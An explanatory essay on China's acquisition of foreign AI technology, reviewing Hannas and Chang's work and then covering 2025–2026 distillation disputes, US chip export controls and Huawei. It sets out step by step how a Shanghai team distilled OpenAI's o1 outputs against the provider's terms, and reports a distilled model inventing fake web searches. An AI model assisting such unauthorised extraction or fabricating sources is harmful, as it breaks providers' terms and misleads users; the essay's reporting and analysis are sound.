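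- set up a task force under the Director of National Intelligence to collect and analyse data on transfers, on a much larger scale than the existing reviews of foreign investment;
- develop standards for judging which transactions benefit the United States and the world, without drawing up lists of banned technologies;
- explain the risks to companies, universities, foreign students and other governments, and American expectations to China;
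- make it easier for foreign AI students, workers and entrepreneurs to stay and become citizens;
- train more Americans in science and technology.

The fourth would change the flow of knowledge most directly, because a researcher who settles in California is less likely to take a start-up to a business park in Tianjin.

### Access without a measure of benefit

Hannas and Chang document China's access to foreign AI well, but they concede more than once that they cannot measure who gains from it. They write that they know of "no metric" for comparing how much American AI laboratories in China benefit each country. They say much the same about Chinese state investment in American incubators, and call the value of Chinese AI students to the United States "a mixed bag".

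Hannas and Chang's counts of research papers cannot separate knowledge that originated in China from knowledge that came from abroad. China had published more AI papers than any other country since 2006, which suggests that the rest of the world was learning from China, but 53 percent of those papers had international co-authors, so some of the knowledge in them came from elsewhere.

Hannas and Chang write that China's spending on foreign technology had "at times" rivalled its budget for domestic research, citing statistics for 1997 to 2005. This is doubtful, because in official figures for 2006, research spending was about 16 times spending on technology imports. The claim probably holds only for an earlier year or under a much wider definition of acquisition.

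Hannas and Chang are also inconsistent about how far anyone coordinates the system. Early on they call much of it "disorganized and duplicative", mostly a product of ad hoc initiatives. In the summary they write that the Chinese state, Chinese organisations and the diaspora have responded to AI "with agility and in lockstep". These descriptions can be partly reconciled. Hannas and Chang show how a State Council priority reappears in ministry plans, then in calls for talent, then on the agendas of associations abroad. Officials and entrepreneurs who read the same directive, and know that money will follow it, can move in the same direction without anyone coordinating them.

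"Lockstep" implies more than that, however, and the earlier description fits the evidence better. Hannas and Chang admit that they usually could not trace the collection of technology for a particular state project to an originating office. Interest in AI was also rising fast in most rich countries in 2017 and 2018, so some of these people would have turned to it without a directive.

### Can a country copy its way to the front?

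In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, an article in *International Security*, Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli argued that imitating weapons has become much harder than most people assume. Before the First World War, Germany could match Britain's new battleships fairly quickly because its existing industries had most of the necessary skills. A stealth fighter is vastly more complex, and its makers rely on tacit knowledge built up inside their organisations over decades, so a rival who steals the files still lacks the knowledge needed to use them. Gilli and Gilli cited China's trouble in matching American stealth aircraft as evidence. China's experience with the Spey engine supports their argument nearly as well.

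Hannas and Chang question the view that a country that borrows so much will always trail the liberal democracies. They cite the article as support for that view, but reply that China does important work in fields it cares about, that the scale of its investment makes success more likely, and that it picks up foreign ideas before others see their value. They add that applying an invention may matter more than making it. Finally, they argue that the Chinese diaspora and international science have made arguments about what "China" can or cannot do "mostly meaningless".

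Hannas and Chang are mostly arguing here against the belief that Chinese culture discourages radical invention. They spend some time on supposed Eastern and Western styles of creativity, a theory too broad to predict what any particular laboratory will do. Little of this answers Gilli and Gilli, who argue that the obstacle is complexity, which any latecomer would face regardless of culture.

The talent programmes provide the better reply to the objection from complexity. If the knowledge that is hardest to copy is in people's heads, a state can try to hire those people. A professor who runs a laboratory in Shenzhen for two months a year works beside her students, whereas Rolls-Royce's advisers never worked beside Xian's engineers. Hannas and Chang do not make this argument explicitly, and their sample cannot show how often knowledge was transferred this way. AI is also easier to copy than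 a fighter aircraft, at least where researchers publish their methods. The objection is stronger for the chips and large-scale engineering behind the strongest models.

### Scientists under suspicion

Some critics object that work of this kind casts suspicion on scientists because of their origins. They drew much of their evidence from the China Initiative, which the US Justice Department launched in November 2018 to pursue economic espionage and trade secret theft. Prosecutors also used it against academics accused of hiding Chinese funding or appointments from American agencies, an offence that need not involve stolen technology.

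Several of the academic cases collapsed. A judge acquitted Anming Hu, an engineer at the University of Tennessee, in September 2021, and prosecutors dropped their charges against Gang Chen of MIT in January 2022. In December 2021, MIT Technology Review found that nearly 90 percent of the China Initiative's defendants were of Chinese heritage. But a jury convicted Charles Lieber, a Harvard chemist who is not of Chinese origin, of lying about his part in the Thousand Talents Plan.

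The department ended the initiative in February 2022. Matthew Olsen, the official in charge, said he had found no bias in the prosecutors' decisions but acknowledged that grouping the cases under that name had fed a harmful perception that the department treated people with ties to China differently.

Hannas and Chang did not inspire the initiative, which began before they published, and they did not call for prosecutions of this kind. According to Munoz, Hannas and his co-authors had disputed the idea that Chinese spies prefer ethnic Chinese recruits in 2013. Still, parts of the 2019 report are open to the criticism. Its list of the "personnel" of extralegal transfer includes organised alumni of Chinese technical universities and Chinese postdoctoral researchers at US government facilities. The postdocs are listed because of their nationality and workplace, whether or not they have passed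 anything on. The remark about a diaspora in lockstep has the same fault, and it contradicts Hannas and Chang's observation that the associations vary in how far they identify with China.

Wrongful suspicion also does practical harm, which Hannas and Chang's fourth recommendation helps to explain. If the United States gains when Chinese AI researchers stay, a policy that frightens them into leaving advances the aims of China's talent programmes.

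### What they have argued since

Hannas's next book on the subject, *China's Quest for Foreign Technology: Beyond Espionage* (Hannas and Tatlow, 2021), has a more accurate title. Joseph Vann called it "a superb anthology" in *China's Insatiable Thirst For Tech*, his review for the security journal *per Concordiam*. The German Council on Foreign Relations, where co-editor Didi Kirsten Tatlow worked, promoted it as an exposé of a "vast and deliberate system" (*China's Quest for Foreign Technology*, 2020).

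The opening chapter is more measured. In *Chinese Technology Transfer*, Hannas and Chang call the system partly a conscious design and partly the result of a practical mindset. They trace it to the 1860s and to the official Zhang Zhidong, who wanted to keep Chinese learning as the "substance" and take Western learning "for application". Critics have long said that nobody can transplant a technology without the society that produced it. Hannas and Chang answer that if the formula is a failure, it is "a remarkably persistent one". They again see little prospect that China will change on its own.

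Their work on AI has since shifted from technology transfer to what Chinese laboratories do differently. In *China's "New Generation" AI-Brain Project* (2021), they described a state-backed attempt to model human cognition. According to a summary of CSET's *China's Cognitive AI Research*, which covers the same field, foreign support is important to China's AI programmes but "is not the main driver". Kuo (2024) asked Chang in *China's Bid to Lead the World in AI* whether China could lead the world in AI by 2030, and she called it "plausible, even probable".

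In *Wuhan's AI Development*, Hannas, Chang and Chou (2025) noted that the success of the Chinese company DeepSeek had made many foreign observers reconsider China's position. They argued that China's leading state-funded institutes were also exploring alternatives to large language models. In *China's Embodied AI*, Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2025) examined one such alternative, the effort to reach human-level intelligence through robots and other systems that learn by acting in the world. They listed plans from national agencies and the Beijing and Shanghai city governments, and found a steep rise in Chinese papers on the subject up to the spring of 2025.

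Plans and papers are better evidence of intention than of success, and Hannas and Chang concede that a few analysts reading open literature get only "a fractional view" of Chinese progress. They propose a large American effort to collect and digest information on Chinese AI, modelled on China's own system for mining foreign technology.

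## Distillation and chip controls in 2025 and 2026

*Distillation* means putting questions to one AI model and training another on the answers. By 2026, the distillation of foreign models was at the centre of American complaints about Chinese AI, though it was not among the sixteen routes that Hannas and Chang listed in 2019. Washington was also tightening its controls on chips, which Chinese laboratories need to build on what they learn.

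### How distillation works

In distillation, a developer sends many questions to a strong "teacher" model, keeps the good answers and uses them to train a weaker "student". The student predicts each answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Software then adjusts the student's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make the teacher's wording more probable. After enough examples, the student answers new questions much as the teacher would.

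Geoffrey Hinton and two colleagues at Google named the technique in 2015. They trained a student model on the full probabilities produced by a teacher model. Probabilities of 90 percent for "cat" and 9 percent for "lynx" give the student more information about a picture than the word "cat" alone. A model's owner has all these numbers, but an outside customer usually gets only finished text, so distilling another company's model is cruder than distilling one's own. American companies routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, Anthropic (2026) called the technique "widely used and legitimate" while accusing three Chinese laboratories of abusing it.

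### The Shanghai project in four steps

In September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, a model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. About ten weeks later *O1 Replication Journey* (Huang, Zou and colleagues, 2024), by a team based mainly at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, explained how to imitate it. The team took o1's answers to mathematics problems and picked about 5,000 in which the model had gone back over its own reasoning. They translated the answers into Chinese with GPT-4o mini, a smaller OpenAI model, and used the resulting 10,750 question-and-answer pairs in two languages to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, an open-weight model whose parameters anyone can download and run.

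Three experts scored the model's answers to 100 general questions, and its average score rose from 81.6 to 88 on one half and from 77.2 to 87.2 on the other. It also became slightly better at rejecting false premises. But its accuracy on one set of factual questions in Chinese fell from 69 to 63 percent, partly because it produced fake web searches with made-up results. Its score on one of three safety tests fell from 92 to 86.5 percent.

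Distillation easily fits the policy's introduction step, and it was far quicker and cheaper than licensing an engine. But the supplier, OpenAI, had not agreed to the transfer. Its terms restrict using its output to develop competing models, with some exceptions. Huang and colleagues wrote that their distillation was strictly for research.

The comparison fails at the digestion stage, because the team needed judgement to choose good examples but didn't have to work out why o1 reasoned well. A model's outputs don't reveal its training data, the reward methods or the failed experiments behind it, and OpenAI let users see only a summary of o1's reasoning. Huang and colleagues suspected that the real advance lay in how o1 searched for solutions and used extra computing time, techniques that distillation let a laboratory skip developing. They worried that young researchers would learn "what works"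 and never "how it works".

Distillation achieves absorption only in part. The laboratory has the capability in the sense that it can run the trained student on its own machines without ever consulting OpenAI again. But it hasn't learned to create a model like o1 from scratch. It is like the pump factory acquiring a machine that makes decent copies of the German pump while its engineers still can't explain why the impeller is curved.

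Re-innovation would require something that the teacher model could not supply. In a separate run, the same team distilled tens of thousands of answers into Qwen2.5-Math-72B. The survey *Scaling of Search and Learning* (2024) identifies the teacher as OpenAI's o1-mini. The student solved 13 of 30 problems from an American mathematics contest, well below o1-mini's 21 and one more than o1-preview, another OpenAI model.

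After distilling a model, a laboratory can improve it beyond its teacher through the model's own trial and error, for instance on problems whose answers a computer can check. Huang and colleagues' conclusion that a distilled model can never truly surpass its teacher is therefore too strong as a general rule, though this further training takes research skill and a lot of computing. A laboratory that stops at distillation must start again with every new American model. *The Shapeshifting Evolution of Chinese Technology Acquisition* (Brazil, 2025) cites a Chinese saying that mocked China's older import programmes for the same cycle of importing, falling behind and importing again.

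Distillation also requires a student model that is already capable. The team chose Qwen2.5-Math for its contest run because the model was exceptionally strong at mathematics before any distillation, which is a literal example of absorptive capacity.

### What Reuters found in Chinese documents

Reuters journalists reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job notices and government documents to see how far distillation had spread. Their article, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, November 2026), describes how it moved from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use. Chinese companies had written software to automate the process, and specialist workers prepared the training material.

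In April 2025, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce training material in languages other than Chinese, which they refined and scored before training smaller Qwen models. In February 2026, researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the food-delivery company Meituan described using GPT-4o to write plans for teams of AI agents working on programming problems, then using those plans to teach a smaller model to organise such teams. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the approach is attractive because a Chinese team can pay for one expensive answer and reuse it many times.

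The government documents encourage distillation but do not instruct companies to distil American models. Officials want AI that is cheap enough to use throughout Chinese manufacturing, and a small student model costs less to run than a large one. A factory could also get a small model by distilling a Chinese one, such as Qwen or DeepSeek.

The review shows that the practice is common and that many Chinese researchers saw no need to hide it. Published papers can't reveal its full extent, because authors choose what to publish, and a company breaking a supplier's terms on a large scale would have little reason to write a paper about it.

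### Accusation and defence

The American accusations concern much more activity. In February 2026 Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had generated over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models in breach of its terms. In June it accused Alibaba of running the largest such campaign it had found so far. By September it had counted five campaigns and nearly 200 million exchanges, 151 million of which it attributed to Alibaba, according to Begeek's *La Chine au cœur de cinq campagnes visant à distiller Claude* (2026). Part of the increase may come from better detection. The figures also depend on Anthropic's own attribution of its traffic to its competitors.

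The US government adopted the charge on 8 September, when the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI named those four companies, along with StepFun and Z.AI, in a joint cybersecurity advisory (2026). The agencies wrote that distillation was "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy, and that it had gone on since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". A claim that the Chinese government knew about the distillation is much weaker than a claim that it directed it, and is consistent with the documents that Reuters found.

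Beijing replied the next day. ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026) reports that foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning attributed Chinese progress to "high-level technological self-reliance". *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports that the commerce ministry described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere, including Americans, use, and accused Washington of a double standard. The ministry also threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies on this pretext. Tian Feng, a former research dean at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, had already compared Anthropic's complaints to kicking away the ladder, as *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) reported in June.

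Chinese officials are right that distillation is an ordinary technique, and their accusers agree. The accusers object that the companies used it on models whose owners had forbidden it. Under Hannas and Chang's 2019 scheme, a breach of contract would count as illegal, though breaking a supplier's terms of use is not necessarily theft of intellectual property. The two governments came closer to discussing this point at private meetings in Chengdu in July, where US officials warned that some of the activity could amount to such theft and Chinese regulators said they were open to acting where it did. AsiaOne reports that the regulators made no concrete commitments.

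### How much distillation explains

A US official familiar with the Chengdu talks told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people who know the Chinese developers' operations called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security policy, estimated that American models were six to nine months ahead of Chinese ones in July 2026 and could have been a year to 18 months ahead without distillation (Seth, 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*). By that estimate, distillation narrowed the gap by six to nine months. Chhabra was arguing for tighter controls that would help his employer, and nobody can observe what the lead would have been without distillation.

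If each of Anthropic's 200 million exchanges ran to 1,000 tokens, the total would be about 1 percent of the 18 trillion tokens on which Alibaba trained Qwen2.5. A few well-chosen examples can still affect a model far more than their share of the data would suggest, as happened with the 10,750 pairs in Shanghai.

Better evidence comes from a delay at Z.AI, also known as Zhipu, after access became harder. The company missed its planned November 2026 release of GLM-5.5, its next flagship model. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites a person familiar with the matter who blamed the delay partly on increasingly effective safeguards against distillation. If so, Z.AI relied on American outputs enough that losing them disrupted its schedule. The company still hoped to finish by the end of the year, until new computing restrictions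 put that in doubt too. This suggests that distillation helps Chinese developers substantially, though the evidence is one anonymous source's account of a short delay at one laboratory. Such a short delay is also hard to reconcile with the view that they could do little without distillation.

DeepSeek is the most disputed case. The NSA, CISA and FBI say that it distilled American models' reasoning abilities to train R1, the model that made it famous in January 2025. DeepSeek's researchers told the referees of their paper in *Nature* that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, although its base model had been trained on web pages that probably included AI-written text. The researchers also published a method that needs no teacher model. They gave an experimental version, R1-Zero, problems with checkable answers and rewarded it when the final answer was right.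 Its accuracy on the mathematics contest that the Shanghai team also used rose from 15.6 to 71 percent. The experiment shows that DeepSeek knew how to produce reasoning without copying it, but doesn't reveal everything that went into the commercial product.

### Which step each American measure targets

US policy now works on several of the four steps at once.

| Measure | What it restricts | Step it mainly affects |
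|---|---|---|
| AI companies' limits on access | Use of American models' outputs | Introduction of foreign AI |
| Chip export controls, from October 2022 | Sales of advanced AI chips to China | Introduction of chips, and absorption of AI methods that need them |
| Data-centre rule of 19 November 2026 | Chinese companies' use of such chips in other countries | Absorption and re-innovation in AI |
| Chip-manufacturing terms in the same rule | Production of advanced chips for designers without US approval | Re-innovation in chips |

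The November rule is the newest of these. Chinese companies had been renting time on Nvidia chips in foreign data centres, which gave them the computing power without importing the hardware. The aim, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), is to bring the restrictions on remote access into line with those on shipping chips. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI in general.)

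According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier now needs a licence to provide advanced chips if it knows that a data centre will use them to give "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. Nvidia's 2022 H100 chip scores roughly 15,800, so about 760 of them would reach the limit. DeepSeek reported training its V3 model on 2,048 chips with the same score. A Chinese company could therefore still rent enough computing power to run experiments or serve a modest number of customers, but not enough to repeat even V3's low-cost training run in the same time.

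Data centres already above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. The rule also requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the customer is American-owned. Within a week, operators in Asia had begun sounding out American clients to replace Chinese demand, according to The Business Times.

The same rule formally repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, including its export control on the parameters of some AI models. Little changed in practice, because the administration had said in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule. The repeal leaves it mainly to the companies that own the models to limit access to them. In July 2026, members of Congress were advancing further bills on chips and chipmaking equipment.

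Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, expects the rule to hurt it. The company usually takes six months between major releases and thinks this could grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing. A person familiar with Z.AI's plans said the new restrictions could delay GLM-5.5 to the first quarter of 2027 or later. Both forecasts come from companies that would like the rule withdrawn, but they are specific and plausible.

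### Do the controls starve Chinese AI or feed Huawei?

The case for chip controls resembles the lesson of the Spey, which Xian's workers failed to master because they built too few engines. An AI laboratory learns by training models, most of which disappoint, and each attempt uses computing time. With fewer chips, its researchers can try fewer ideas, however well they understand the foreign work.

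Huawei, the telecommunications company that makes China's leading AI chips, can fill only part of the gap. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Epoch AI (2026) estimated that Huawei's Horinger site in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres, has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world. China has plenty of electricity, so that is not the constraint. Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best ones use more energy for the same work. The comparison covers only two sites, but a fourteen-to-one difference is unlikely to come only from the choice of sites.

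Opponents answer that the controls give Chinese chipmakers a large group of customers who have nowhere else to go, and whom the chipmakers could not easily have won themselves. In high-speed rail, guaranteed orders gave factories the practice they needed. A laboratory that can't buy from Nvidia has to help make Huawei's chips work. In December 2026, DeepSeek said that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips were handling substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, according to TechNode (2026), in *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*. This is real progress, though answering users' questions is less demanding on chips than training a new model.

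China's record with supercomputers is longer. Brazil notes that the National University of Defense Technology built its Tianhe-1 around 2010 with thousands of Intel and AMD processors. The US government restricted the university's access to American chips in 2015. Its later Tianhe-3 uses Chinese chips that appear to be one or two generations behind the best, yet it competes with the fastest American machines. Brazil counts this as a success for re-innovation, but he still thinks export controls help slow China down, despite a revival in smuggling. A state can also afford to build a few supercomputers with inferior chips by using more of them. Commercial AI needs far more chips, and Huawei's greatest weakness is production volume.

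Scarcity may also have encouraged Chinese laboratories to do more with each chip. In 2024 DeepSeek introduced multi-head latent attention, which compresses the memory a language model keeps of the text it has read. DeepSeek reported that its V2 model needed 93 percent less of this memory than its predecessor. On 23 November 2026 Z.AI released GLM-5.4, which it built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. The company says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models with two to three trillion. Both methods are original and could not have come from another model's answers. The controls are probably only part of the reason for these advances, because every AI company wants lower costs.

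On balance, the evidence suggests that controls slow absorption, at least for the next few years. Z.AI and Moonshot would not fear losing access to Nvidia chips abroad if Huawei could already replace them at home. The longer-term effect is less certain and depends heavily on whether Chinese factories can produce good chips in quantity. Restrictions on chipmaking equipment may therefore eventually matter more than restrictions on chips.

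### American companies on Chinese models

AI technology now moves in the other direction too. On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairmen of two House committees reported that American start-ups and large companies were adopting Chinese open-weight models because they were cheap, easy to customise and good. The Record (2026), in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*, lists Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor among their examples. In early December Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models on an index kept by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, as Sebastian Raschka (2026) noted in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*

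These companies are following something like the Chinese sequence. They download a foreign model, run it on their own machines, train it further on their own data and sell the product under their own name. They get more than a distiller does, because they have the parameters and the developer's permission to use them. But they don't get the training data or the experience of building the model, so they might not be able to make the next version if Moonshot or Alibaba stopped releasing parameters. Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max in November without releasing the parameters.

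The chairmen called the trend a security risk and warned that removing the models later would take years. They recommended barring the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open models to replace them. In 2006, Chinese planners gave much the same reasons for wanting to rely less on foreign technology.
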